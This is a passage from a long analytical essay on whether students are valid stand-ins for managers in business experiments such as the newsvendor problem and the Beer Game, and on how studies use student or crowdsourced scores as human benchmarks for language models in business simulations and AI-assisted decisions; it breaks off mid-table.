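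Extensive practice helps. In *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* (Brokesova, Deck and Peliova, 2025), players chose a stock level and saw new results every few seconds. They saw hundreds of outcomes, compared with a few dozen in earlier experiments, according to the Culverhouse College of Business in *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*. The pull towards the average became much weaker or disappeared, and some of the improvement carried over to the ordinary version of the task. Brokesova and colleagues attribute the improvement to repeated feedback on the same order rather than to trying many different ones. Bolton and Katok had used a related idea in *Learning-by-Doing in the Newsvendor Problem* (2008), where some players could change their order only once every ten rounds and so saw ten results for each choice.

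Ability also seems to matter more than time in the job. Moritz, Hill and Donohue (2013), in *Individual differences in the newsvendor problem*, tested supply-chain professionals and people from a business school for cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a tempting answer before accepting it. For example, if five machines take five minutes to make five parts, many people say that 100 machines would take 100 minutes to make 100 parts, but the answer is five minutes. Cognitive reflection predicted performance better than years of experience, managerial position or college major did. This could help explain why the higher-ranking managers did better in Bolton and colleagues' experiment, if companies tend to promote people who check their answers.

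Managers also make costly ordering mistakes at work. In 1996, Fisher and Raman reported that an algorithm they had designed for a fashion manufacturer increased profits by about 60% compared with the managers' unaided decisions. The gain could have come from better forecasts as well as better orders, so it does not show that these managers ordered too close to average demand.

### The Beer Game

The Beer Game, developed at MIT, adds delays and other people to the ordering problem. Each team runs a supply chain of a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, with one player in charge of each. Every week, players ship beer to their customer and order more from their supplier, except the factory, which brews its own. Orders and shipments both take time to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes but cannot yet deliver costs $1. The players may not discuss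 their plans, and only the retailer sees how much the public buys.

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed games in which the public bought four cases of beer a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. This was the only outside change in the market, but factory orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases. The variance of the factories' orders was 5.5 times that of the retailers'. Players typically ran out of beer, built up a backlog that peaked at an average of 35 cases, and later had as many as 40 cases in stock. Teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same information.

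An invented example shows how a small change in demand can have such a large effect. A player keeps 12 cases in stock, and each order arrives three weeks later. The player's customer has always bought four cases a week but now buys eight. The table compares a player who forgets about beer already on order with one who counts it. Both know that demand will stay at eight.

| Week | Order if the player forgets | Stock | Order if the player counts | Stock |
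|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 12 |
| 7 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 12 |

The forgetful player orders eight cases of beer each week plus whatever is missing from stock. The first larger order does not arrive until week 4, so in weeks 2 and 3 the player orders the same missing cases again. The stock then rises to 32 cases, and the player stops ordering. The careful player orders 20 cases in week 1: eight to cover current sales, four to rebuild the stock and eight to increase the amount on its way. After that, the player can ignore the falling stock because enough beer is coming.

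Even the careful player's supplier sees orders jump from four to 20, although the public is buying only eight. If the supplier thinks that 20 is the new weekly demand and follows the same careful rule, it will order 68. The swings can therefore get larger further up the chain even if everyone remembers what is on order, because each player may mistake a one-off correction for a lasting change in demand. Forgetting what is on order makes the swings worse and keeps them going. Economists and operations researchers call this growth the bullwhip effect.

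Sterman tested whether players forget by fitting a rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

Orders cannot fall below zero. The number α measures how quickly the player corrects a shortage, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. In the table, β is 0 for the forgetful player and 1 for the careful player. The average β among Sterman's players was 0.34, and only five of the 44 took account of more than two thirds of the beer on order.

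A player's costs depend heavily on who else is on the team, as two of the factories show. One factory's player ignored the beer on order completely, and when the distributor's orders rose from four cases to 20, the factory's rose from four to 50. The other factory's player took full account of the beer on order, and when the distributor's orders rose to 50, the factory's rose by less.

Sterman's 44 players included undergraduate, MBA and doctoral students, executives on short courses and senior executives from a computer company. He analysed them together, so his results show that the mixed group played badly, but not whether executives played as badly as students. He also discarded 37 of 48 games because of bookkeeping errors. Games with the most extreme swings and highest costs were slightly more likely to contain these errors, so the remaining players were probably a little better than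 average.

Instructors who used the game to train managers in farming, ranching and natural resources collected ten years of results, in which the managers did as badly as typical players and often worse. Younger players were quicker to cut their orders when stock piled up. Age may explain part of the difference, as it seemed to in the guessing game.

Players' explanations for their losses suggest why experience might not help. After the game, Sterman's players sketched what they thought the public had bought. Most drew purchases rising to a peak of between 12 and 40 cases and then falling. They blamed these imaginary swings for their losses, and many said that better forecasts would have helped. Few suspected that their own orders were the cause, and some refused to believe the real figures. A manager who blames customers for every surplus at work could likewise experience many surpluses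 without learning to count the goods on order.

The bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely up the supply chain, persisted in later experiments even after researchers removed common causes such as changing prices and bulk orders. Letting players see one another's stock reduced the swings somewhat, mainly by helping those further up the chain anticipate their customers' needs.

Real companies use computers to record what is on order, and Sterman thinks individual managers are unlikely to forget it. He suggests that in industries such as commercial construction, each company knows its own plans but not its competitors'. Several developers may respond to the same shortage of offices, just as the forgetful player orders the same missing beer several times. Students in the Beer Game could then be useful stand-ins for a whole industry, even if few of its managers would make the same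 mistake with their own stock.

### Entrepreneurs and MBA students

In the newsvendor problem and the Beer Game, participants know the goal and the available choices. But someone starting a company first has to decide what to sell and to whom. In *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making*, Dew, Read and colleagues (2009) gave 27 expert entrepreneurs and 37 MBA students the same imaginary product, a game about entrepreneurship called Venturing. The participants thought aloud while identifying possible customers and competitors. They then received market research figures and decided which customers to target, what price to charge and how to sell.

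The entrepreneurs had founded an average of about seven companies each, and all had taken at least one public. They approached the task very differently from the students.

| | Entrepreneurs | MBA students |
|---|---|---|
| Different potential markets named by the group | 28 | 12 |
| Mentioned partnerships | 55% | 10% |
| Worried about costs or available money | 24 of 27 | 16 of 37 |
| Comments about costs or available money | 108 | 27 |
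| Comments about the venture as a whole | 123 | 5 |

About half of the entrepreneurs said they did not believe the market research, compared with two or three of the students. One entrepreneur preferred to start selling at once: "my market research would actually be hands on actual selling". Both groups rarely mentioned gut feeling, and the entrepreneurs did not rely on it more than the students did.

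Dew and colleagues call the students' approach predictive because the students chose a target market from forecasts and then worked out how to reach it. They call the entrepreneurs' approach effectual, meaning that the entrepreneurs started with the money, knowledge and contacts they had and asked what they could do with them.

Some of the contrast could come from how the researchers measured it. The entrepreneurs talked more, which gave them more opportunities to mention any topic, although they would have had to talk several times as much to account for the gap in comments about money. The researchers also combined measures into a single score that clearly separated the groups. But they included only measures on which these same participants had already differed significantly, so the score was bound to separate them to some extent.

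The experiment also cannot show that the entrepreneurs' approach was better. Nobody launched the product, so there were no sales or profits to compare. The researchers chose only entrepreneurs who had succeeded, which excluded founders who ignored market research and failed. If distrust of forecasts makes both great success and failure more likely, a study of only successful founders will make that distrust look wiser than it is.

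The students had also worked in large organisations for 11 years on average, mainly in managerial roles, so many would count as managers in other studies. The experiment may therefore compare founders with managers from large organisations as much as it compares experts with students. Dew and colleagues suspected another cause, the MBA course, which teaches students to analyse a market before entering it. They also acknowledged that the entrepreneurs were much older.

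They later gave the task to 34 corporate executives with an average of almost 15 years' experience in large organisations. *Microfoundations for New Market Creation* (2018) compares these executives with the same 27 entrepreneurs. The executives as a group named 19 different markets, compared with the entrepreneurs' 28, and were much more likely to judge an opportunity by market size. Only eight executives mentioned partnerships, compared with 15 entrepreneurs.

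The executives thus fell between the MBA students and the entrepreneurs. About 24% of executives mentioned partnerships, compared with 10% of the students, a gap that chance could easily explain in groups of this size. MBA students look like much better stand-ins for corporate executives than for founders. This comparison does not establish whether business education produced the students' approach, because the researchers recruited the executives from alumni of an executive education programme. Founders with MBAs, or executives who had never taken a business course, would be a better test.

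### Do simulation scores predict careers?

In the larger business school simulations, teams of students compete with one another. If the best players later become the most successful managers, the game's score probably measures something that matters at work. In *The External Validity of a Business Management Game* (1986), Wolfe and Roberts followed up students five years after they had played and reported that those who had done better in the game tended to have more successful careers.

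A link between game scores and later career success can be real but too weak to predict much about one person. Suppose the correlation is 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If an employer picks two former players at random, the one with the higher score will have the more successful career about 60% of the time, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. A business school comparing hundreds of graduates could still detect the pattern.

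Even if game scores predicted careers, the game might not measure managerial skill in particular, because intelligence, hard work and ambition can help someone both win a simulation and get promoted. The newsvendor results make this a serious possibility, since cognitive reflection predicted performance better than experience or position did. Researchers could check whether game scores still predict careers among people with the same grades and reasoning test results.

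Scores also depend a good deal on luck, because a team's profit depends on its rivals' mistakes, much as a Beer Game player's costs depend on the other three players. An experimenter could measure how much of the score is due to the player by having each person run the same company several times against the same computer rivals, with different random events each time. If the rankings changed completely from one game to the next, the scores could not predict careers or anything else about the players.

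A tie between students and managers in a simulation is hard to interpret. If the game rewards quick calculation but doesn't test the ability to hire good people or calm an angry customer, managers may tie with students while being far better at running a real company. The tie would still be useful to a researcher who wanted to know whether both groups order too much beer in a supply-chain simulation.

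## Student scores as the human benchmark for AI

Researchers have begun to give business games to AI systems and compare their scores with those of people, usually students. If a language model runs an imaginary company better than a class of MBA students, a reader may conclude that it would also outperform managers. Evidence that students and managers react alike to a change in the rules gives this conclusion little support, because the conclusion depends on how well each group plays. It can hold even if students and managers score differently, as long as managers also score below the AI.

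### A battery company run by language models

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 language models play Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player manages a battery company for eight years. At the start, about 80% of revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from supercapacitors, a newer technology. Each year the player chooses 14 numbers: a sales forecast and a price for each product, and the research spending on each of five possible improvements per product. The research budget cannot exceed 3% of forecast revenue, which is never enough to fund everything.

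Sales of the old batteries fall around the fourth year whatever the player does. Supercapacitors need several years of steady investment before many customers want them, but then sales can grow very quickly. A player who ignores them can make good profits and still end up with a shrinking company, while one who invests too much too early runs out of money. Players are also fired for bad results, such as sales at half the forecast or three straight years of losses. They face no live rivals, only news of competition and falling prices, so the game tests planning more than strategic play.

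Allen and McDonald measured total profit, total revenue and the revenue from supercapacitors in the final year. They rescaled each measure from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best and averaged the three. Their human benchmark was the first complete runs of 249 second-year MBA students, who took a course on strategic innovation at a leading American university in five different years between 2018 and 2025. The table shows how some of the best-known models scored.

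| Date of runs | Above the student average | Below the student average |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| December 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 |

The top scorer was o3-mini. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made high profits but spent little on supercapacitors, and they tended to get fired earlier. Allen and McDonald describe a decline among the newest models. Release dates cannot fully explain the scores, because o3 and o4-mini have the same April 2025 release date, yet one scored above the student average and the other below it.

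The ranking also depends on the rules and the instructions. In an easier version in which players cannot be fired, GPT-5.2 came first in December 2025 and o3-mini did noticeably worse. In the standard version, o3-mini had often done well because its cautious pricing kept it from being fired. When the models were told to earn as much revenue as possible from the new technology, GPT-5 improved slightly, while o3-mini neglected the old business and did much worse.

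None of the models in the paper came out in 2026. In March 2026 the project's public results page, *BBB Benchmark*, still reported a recent regression by the latest models. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the results, good or bad, don't show how current AI would do.

Allen and McDonald call the comparison with students imperfect. The course covered disruptive technologies and the balance between old and new businesses, so students probably expected the simulation's lesson. This would have helped them most with supercapacitors, where GPT-5 did badly. Managers who had never taken the course might have made GPT-5's mistake too.

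The students also played outside class, and some in the later years may have used ChatGPT despite instructions not to. If they did, it had no obvious benefit, since the classes of 2023 to 2025 averaged about 14% less revenue than those of 2018 and 2020.

Despite these caveats, Allen and McDonald's introduction calls the students' results "historical human manager simulation scores" and says that some models match or surpass them. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites the paper as showing that language models outperform "human decision-makers" in simulations, without mentioning that the humans were students or that the newer models did poorly.

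### How good would managers have to be?

Suppose a model beats students. Whether it would also beat managers depends on two gaps:

managers' score − AI's score = (managers' score − students' score) − (AI's score − students' score)

The managers outperform the AI if their advantage over students is larger than the AI's. Nobody has measured the managers' advantage in Back Bay Battery, but the advantage they would need to outperform the AI can be calculated.

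The combined score is no use for this calculation because a run's score depends on which other runs are in the data. The table gives an invented example with two measures. The worst result on each is 0, and the best result for new-technology revenue stays at 100.

| | Profit | New-technology revenue | Score if the best profit is 100 | Score if the best profit is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 80 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
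| Player B | 40 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Player A leads Player B until somebody else earns a profit of 200, and then Player B leads, although neither has changed a decision. Adding a group of managers to the data could likewise reorder the models, which would not happen if they were ranked by dollars of profit.

The 249 students earned an average total profit of $62.1 million. The standard error was $5.1 million, so the standard deviation across students was about $80 million. The AI profits in the next table are invented. The last column assumes that students' profits follow a bell-shaped distribution.

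| AI's average profit | Advantage over students that managers need to draw level | The same advantage as a percentage | Students who still beat the AI's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | $7.9 million | 13% | 46% |
| $80 million | $17.9 million | 29% | 41% |
| $100 million | $37.9 million | 61% | 32% |
| $140 million | $77.9 million | 125% | 17% |

A model that earned $80 million would lead students by 29%. Student scores vary so much that managers could erase that lead by outscoring students by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. In the experiments described earlier, Dutch lobbyists earned 13% more per round than students, which would not be enough to erase it, while Pittsburgh MBA students earned 41% more than undergraduates, which would. Those experiments used different games, so they only show that advantages of this size occur.

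A researcher would need about 440 managers to reliably detect an advantage of $17.9 million over these 249 students. How managers compare with students could also differ for revenue or supercapacitors, just as GPT-5 led on one measure and trailed on another.

If managers do worse than students, a model that loses to students may still beat managers, and a student benchmark will make it look weaker than it is.

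### AI teams in the Beer Game

AI's leads over students are much larger in the Beer Game. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, put a language model in charge of each of the four companies in the supply chain. In the best arrangement, agents running Llama 4 Maverick had costs up to 67% below those of student teams at Georgia Tech. The benchmark came from more than 100 undergraduates in 12 classes, or roughly 25 teams of four. A longer paper by the same researchers, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), raised the figure to 80% with Qwen-3 4B, a much smaller model. All these models date from 2025.

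The agents behind these figures had help that the students lacked. A coordinating program told every agent, not just the retailer, how much customers were buying, and a budget limit prevented panic orders. The researchers also tried many models and settings before reporting the best. Agents without this help make a fairer comparison. Their costs were still lower than the student teams' costs, by 33% with GPT-5 mini and 77% with Qwen-3 4B, so Qwen's lead hardly depended on the extra information.

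To match Qwen-3 4B, managers would have to run the supply chain at less than a quarter of the students' cost. Long and colleagues defend their benchmark by citing three earlier studies in which students and managers got comparable results in the Beer Game. The ten years of training sessions described in the previous section also support it, since managers did as badly as typical players or worse. Managers are therefore very unlikely to outperform students by enough to overturn the result. Students seem to be an adequate benchmark here, although Long and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the agents as exceeding "human experts".

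However, beating people at the Beer Game is a low bar. Teams in Sterman's study had costs ten times as high as a simple ordering rule would have produced. If the Georgia Tech teams were equally far from the rule, agents that cut the teams' costs by 80% would still have costs twice as high as the rule's.

The agents were also erratic, which their averages don't show. Over 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst game. Working back from the published percentages gives a student average of about 5,900 using GPT-5 mini's costs and about 6,900 using Qwen's. These two estimates should match, but GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than either. A company with one supply chain may prefer a manager who is slightly worse on average but never has a disaster.

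### First attempts and best players

A human benchmark also depends on how much practice the players have had. The MBA students in Back Bay Battery were on their first attempt, and the models started afresh in every run, so the comparison is a fair test of how each handles an unfamiliar problem. But students who play again can draw on their first attempt, which gives them an advantage over a model with no record of its earlier runs. In the invented example, students who earned $18 million more on their second attempt would overtake the model that averaged $80 million.

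Researchers who adjust a model's instructions after seeing its results give it a kind of practice. Long and colleagues ran hundreds of games while comparing models, instructions and safeguards, so their best setup benefited from many attempts at the problem. The students had no comparable chance to find out what worked.

Some comparisons use the best human players instead of the average. In 2024, a team that included Hamza Mudassir and Kamal Munir of the University of Cambridge compared GPT-4o with people who ran a simulated American car company. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), 344 people took part between February and July, and Mudassir owned the firm that designed the game. Some were students at universities in Central or South Asia, and the others held senior positions at a bank in South Asia. The researchers compared GPT-4o with only four of the players,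 the top two students and two executives.

Players had to raise the company's market value for as long as possible before a virtual board fired them. According to the researchers' account, reprinted in The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), GPT-4o beat the top human players on nearly every measure, including profit and market share, but the board fired it sooner than it fired the students. GPT-4o had pursued growth so hard that it could not cope when a shock modelled on Covid-19 hit demand, prices and supplies. The best students had avoided rigid contracts and kept their inventories low.

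The board also fired the executives sooner than the students, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence, though TechSpot reports that the executives outlasted GPT-4o. If executives in general last less time than students, a student benchmark is too demanding a test of whether AI can match executives. Two executives are too few to establish this, and both were bankers, although the task was to run a car company.

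Picking the top players makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the best of a large group usually beat the best of a small one. Suppose 300 of the players had been students and 44 executives, and the two groups were equally good. The top two students would still score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, and the top two executives only about 2.0.

Luck inflates top scores too. Someone who came first among hundreds in a single game probably had good luck as well as good judgement, and would tend to do worse in a second game. A researcher who wants to compare AI with the best humans should therefore choose them by their scores in one game and use their scores in another for the comparison.

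### Managers recruited online

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde compared how well AI and people they describe as experienced managers could predict which of two projects on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter would raise more money. They chose 30 American technology projects that were still collecting pledges, so nobody could look up the answers and no model could have learned them in training. Each of 19 language models judged every pair of projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. The models made these judgments between 31 October and 2 November 2025.

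The researchers recruited 346 managers through Prolific, gave each three pairs of projects, and combined the answers into one ranking. Three "MBA-trained investors" each ranked all 30 projects on their own. The table compares their accuracy with the best model's.

| | Pairs in the right order | Correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 79% | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 67% | 0.45 |
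| Managers' combined ranking | 56% | 0.19 |
| Weakest investor | 52% | 0.04 |
| Guessing | 50% | 0 |

The best model was clearly ahead of the managers. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. (Elsewhere in the paper, the best investor's 67% becomes roughly 60%.)

The managers did much better on a measure closer to what an investor cares about. Csaszar and colleagues divided the money raised by each ranking's top five projects by the money raised by the five most successful projects. The managers' ranking scored 85%, about as much as many of the leading models and far more than the best investor's 50%. Two projects, a finger-worn computer controller and a modular vacuum cleaner, had raised 78% of the money that went to the true top five, so any ranking with both in its top five would score at least 78%. This measure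 is therefore weak evidence that the managers were as good as the models, but it does show that the size of the AI's lead depends on which outcome is measured.

The rewards gave the managers little reason to think hard. Each received $7.50, and five people drawn at random from the most accurate 10% shared another $225. Being in that top group was worth about $6.40 on average, far below the $20 that Croson suggests for making an undergraduate concentrate. Skill also had little effect on who reached the top group. Someone guessing has a one-in-eight chance of getting three pairs right, and someone who is right 56% of the time has about a one-in-six chance. The investors had more at stake, since each received $400 and the best received another $400.

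The form of the task may have favoured the models. People and models read the same summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 had written from the project pages, without the pictures that Kickstarter's customers see. Managers at work could have looked at the product or called the founders. Predicting sales is also only part of strategy, and no participant had to anticipate a rival.

### Judging a board meeting

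Researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School compared AI with executives in a discussion instead of a game. *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) reports that six boards of human executives and one board of AI agents worked through the same business case in a two-hour meeting. Human experts and AI assessors then rated the boards on eight criteria, including the quality of the decision, the use of facts and the chair's performance.

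The AI board did better on almost everything. The assessors said the human boards circled around the options and made little use of the documents sent out beforehand, while the AI board quoted figures and set out next steps. The AI board was weaker on the personal side of governance. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, a summary of the researchers' article, gives trust-building and empathy as examples.

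Most of the eight criteria concern how well a board conducts its discussion. Nobody carried out the decisions, so the ratings cannot show which board would have made the company more successful. Language models are very good at producing orderly, well-referenced text, and the AI assessors may have rated text like their own more highly. The experiment is good evidence that executives prepare badly for meetings and an AI board does not. That difference could matter a great deal in practice, but it does not show that the AI has better judgement.

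### Who the humans were

Comparing AI with practitioners is better than comparing it with students only if the practitioners are who the researchers say they are. The table compares the labels given to participants with what the studies report about them.

| Study | Label | Who took part | Evidence of their standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and McDonald | "human manager" | 249 second-year MBA students | Enrolment in a course |
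| Long and colleagues | "human experts" | More than 100 undergraduates | Enrolment in a course |
| Cambridge simulation | "human CEOs" | Two students and two bank executives in the final comparison | University or employer |
| Csaszar and colleagues | "experienced managers" | 346 employed American adults | Their own answers to Prolific and the researchers |
| Csaszar and colleagues | "MBA-trained investors" | Three current MBA students or recent graduates | A known MBA programme and earlier jobs in finance or consulting |
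| INSEAD and Wharton | "executives" | Six boards | None given by Stern or in INSEAD's summary |

The students are the best-documented participants. To check whether the Prolific managers were paying attention and whether they were using AI, Csaszar and colleagues logged keystrokes and hid text in the project descriptions that would give away an AI-written answer. They excluded 22 of the 368 people they had recruited. These checks could not show what anyone did for a living. A person who once supervised two colleagues and compared quotes from suppliers could truthfully claim managerial experience and experience in evaluating business alternatives.

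The three investors had the closest supervision. They worked from paper on camera, with no access to AI or search engines. But some or all of them may have been students, so the study's expert benchmark may also rest partly on student scores.

If a fifth of the 346 people were not really managers and guessed at random, while the real managers were right 57.5% of the time, the group would be right 56% of the time. That many impostors would explain very little of the gap between the group's score and the best model's 79%. Careless answers from the real managers are a more serious worry, because they could affect everyone's score.

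### Reporting a human benchmark

The fullest current guidance is a checklist that Wei, Paskov and colleagues published in 2025 in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. They reviewed 115 studies that measured human performance for comparison with AI and argued that the usual methods are neither rigorous nor transparent enough to support claims of superhuman performance. Their recommendations cover benchmark design, participant recruitment, and the analysis and documentation of results. They advise researchers to say which population the participants represent, test people and AI in comparable ways, and report how uncertain the scores are.

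For a comparison with managers, this means reporting at least the following:

- the participants' jobs and experience, and how the researchers checked them
- how many people the researchers invited, tested and excluded
- what the participants earned, how long they spent and whether they had played before
- what information and help each side had, including any tuning of the AI's instructions
- the average, the spread and the best results in raw units, for both people and AI
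- the exact version of each model, the number of runs and their dates

Allen and McDonald meet much of this standard. They give the size and average results of each year's class, list the model versions and run dates, and warn beneath their charts that the students played under different conditions. The weakness is the phrase "human manager". It would be more accurate to say that in August 2025, o3-mini scored higher on average than 249 second-year MBA students had on their first attempt. This wording is less striking, but it lets readers see what would have to be true of managers for the same result to hold.

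Allen and McDonald have published their code and the students' average profit and revenue in dollars. Anyone with access to the simulation could therefore run a 2026 model under the same rules and compare its results with those of the same students. A business school could also add a class of working managers to the comparison.

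## Managers who use AI, and AI used in place of managers

A manager is more likely to use an AI system, or to face a rival who does, than to compete against one. Researchers usually study these situations with students or people recruited online. A few have replaced the participants with language models told to act as people. Students who use AI may gain more or less from it than managers would. Language models that imitate people add another source of error, because the people they have been compared with are seldom managers.

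### Why the same advice can help a novice and harm an expert

Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to enter a market, and can change each answer after seeing an AI system's answer. Without help, a novice would be right 60 times and an expert 90 times. The AI is right 80 times, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The table compares a novice and an expert who each switch to the AI's answer in half of their disagreements with it, and a second expert who is good at telling when the AI is wrong.

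| | Novice who gives way half the time | Expert who gives way half the time | Expert who can judge the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Mistakes the AI could correct | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Right answers the AI could spoil | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Mistakes corrected | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Right answers spoiled | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Right with AI | 70 | 85 | 94 |
| Effect of AI | +10 | −5 | +4 |

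An experimenter who tested only novices would report that AI improves decisions by 10 points. Among experts the effect would be less than half as large, or negative. More generally, if a person is right with probability *s*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and the person gives way in a share *f* of disagreements whoever is right, the AI changes the person's accuracy by

f × a(1 − s) − f × s(1 − a) = f(a − s)

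People who cannot judge the advice therefore gain from an AI that is more accurate than they are and lose from one that is less accurate. As models improve, more of these people gain. If the AI were right 95 times in 100, even the expert who gives way half the time would gain 2.5 points, and the novice would gain 17.5.

People's confidence affects how often they defer to AI advice, and their knowledge of the subject affects whether they defer when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A confident manager may under-rely on a good system and gain nothing from it, while an unsure student accepts all of its advice. The difference could also run the other way, so researchers have to measure it. However, 20 of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis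 reviewed used novices rather than experts.

The formula also suggests why adding people to an AI may not improve its accuracy. People who are less accurate than the AI can help only if they know when to overrule it. In the Kickstarter study, where the best model was much more accurate than the managers, Csaszar and colleagues found that hybrid teams of people and AI did no better than that model alone.

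### An exam with a chatbot

*Leveling Up or Leveling Down?* (Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a chatbot helps users of different skill levels. In late 2023, 141 people, almost all students, sat a mock business-school exam at Aarhus University in Denmark. Everyone watched a video about a company's problems motivating its staff, then spent 22 minutes answering a question about it without AI. They had another 22 minutes for a second question, and some of them could use GPT-4 to answer it. Two of the researchers marked the answers from 1 to 10.

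The table shows average marks on the second question. Weak students are those who had scored 5 or less on the first.

| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak students | 3.8 | 5.4 | +1.6 |
| Strong students | 5.8 | 5.6 | −0.2 |

With the chatbot, weak students did almost as well as strong ones. Bergenholtz and colleagues also conclude that strong students got worse, but they base this on a fall in these students' marks between the two questions, which is poor evidence. Some of the high first marks were probably lucky, so a fall was likely with or without AI. The strong students without the chatbot seem to have slipped back too, since they averaged only 5.8. Compared with them, the strong students with the chatbot lost 0.2 marks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

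The average benefit is also uncertain. The researchers assigned the chatbot to whole sessions rather than to individuals, and students in the chatbot sessions scored one mark higher on the first question, before they had used it (5.6 against 4.6). On the second question they scored 1.2 marks higher. Adjusting for marks on the first question reduces the estimated benefit to 0.8 marks.

Interviews with 18 of the chatbot users suggest how it could help weak students without helping strong ones. Weak students felt lost on the first question and were relieved to have something to copy. Strong students planned to combine the chatbot's ideas with their own but found its long answers hard to digest in the time available, and many ended up copying too. One described the result as "basically, 99% ChatGPT". If both groups hand in much the same text, their marks will converge on the mark that text would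 get, as *f*(*a* − *s*) predicts when *f* is close to 1.

Managers could resemble either group. An experienced manager may know more about motivating staff than any of the students, but may not have written an exam answer in 20 years. Managers also seldom have to finish a strategy in 22 minutes, and with more time they might edit the chatbot's text instead of copying it.

More skilled people sometimes gain more from AI. Bergenholtz and colleagues describe an experiment by Otis and co-authors in which Kenyan entrepreneurs got advice from a chatbot. The stronger performers improved and the weaker ones got worse. Their questions help explain this. Stronger entrepreneurs asked narrow questions and got advice they could carry out, while weaker ones asked vague questions and got advice they couldn't. In the exam, everyone had the same question to put to the chatbot, but in business the quality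 of the advice, *a*, depends partly on the user. A researcher therefore can't adjust a student result to fit managers by assuming that more skilled people always gain less.

### Experienced and less experienced managers

*Beyond Black Boxes*, by Arnaldo Camuffo and co-authors, reports an experiment in which people with different amounts of management experience used the same AI. The researchers recruited 976 people on Prolific in December 2024. They call them managers, although the recruitment criteria they list are a degree, a good record on Prolific and residence in the United States or Britain. On average, participants were 40 years old and reported four years of managerial experience.

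Each participant wrote a plan for a profitable technology company that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, then revised it. A third worked alone. Others could consult GPT-4o through an ordinary chat window. The rest saw an identical window connected to a system the researchers had built from GPT-4o. One part of the system read each request and passed it either to an assistant that drafted strategies or to one that coached the user in a particular method of strategic reasoning. Two experts who did not know who had used AI rated every plan from 1 to 5.

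The table shows how much more the ratings improved with AI than without it. The last column follows approximately from the other two.

| | Everyone (976) | Ten or more years as a manager (184) | Less than ten years (792) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +0.26 | +0.20 | +0.27 |
| Purpose-built system | −0.03 | +0.42 | −0.14 |

Using the less experienced people as stand-ins for the experienced managers would have given roughly the right answer about ordinary GPT-4o. The estimated effects on the two groups have the same sign and are similar in size, but there were only 184 experienced managers, so the true effect on them could have been zero or twice as large as on the others. For the purpose-built system, the stand-ins would have given the wrong direction of effect. A company that tried that system on graduate trainees would have discarded a tool that may help its senior staff.

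The reversal needs confirmation. A gap that large between the two groups would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if it were the only one the researchers had examined. But they also looked separately at people with doctorates and at several other outcomes, and they describe the experiment as exploratory. Ten years in management also doesn't prove expertise. Experienced managers may have gained more because they more often asked the system to evaluate or refine their ideas, while people with doctorates more often handed it the whole task.

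In *Beyond Black Boxes*, the purpose-built system raised experienced managers' confidence by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.23 in the whole sample. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that these managers produced better plans "without confidence inflation". Some of their extra confidence may have been justified, since their plans had improved. The increase was harder to justify among people with doctorates. Those who used the purpose-built system raised their estimate of the plan's chance of success by 8.4 percentage points more than those without AI, but the experts saw no clear improvement in their plans.

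### Choosing a startup under time pressure

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) also recruited its 348 participants through Prolific, but they had a better claim to be managers because they had to have held a job with responsibility for business strategy. Of these, 110 described themselves as top-level employees and 133 as managers, and the participants averaged 13 years in their field. As in the Kickstarter study, all of this was self-reported.

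Kanis and colleagues showed participants videos for two products that had sought money on Kickstarter, a water-filter bottle that had succeeded and a charging device for power sockets that had failed. Participants listed each product's strengths and weaknesses and predicted which would succeed. The researchers gave about half the participants a chatbot based on GPT-4o and limited some of them to three minutes per product. They then counted how many kinds of consideration, such as costs or market size, each participant listed across the two products.

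| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
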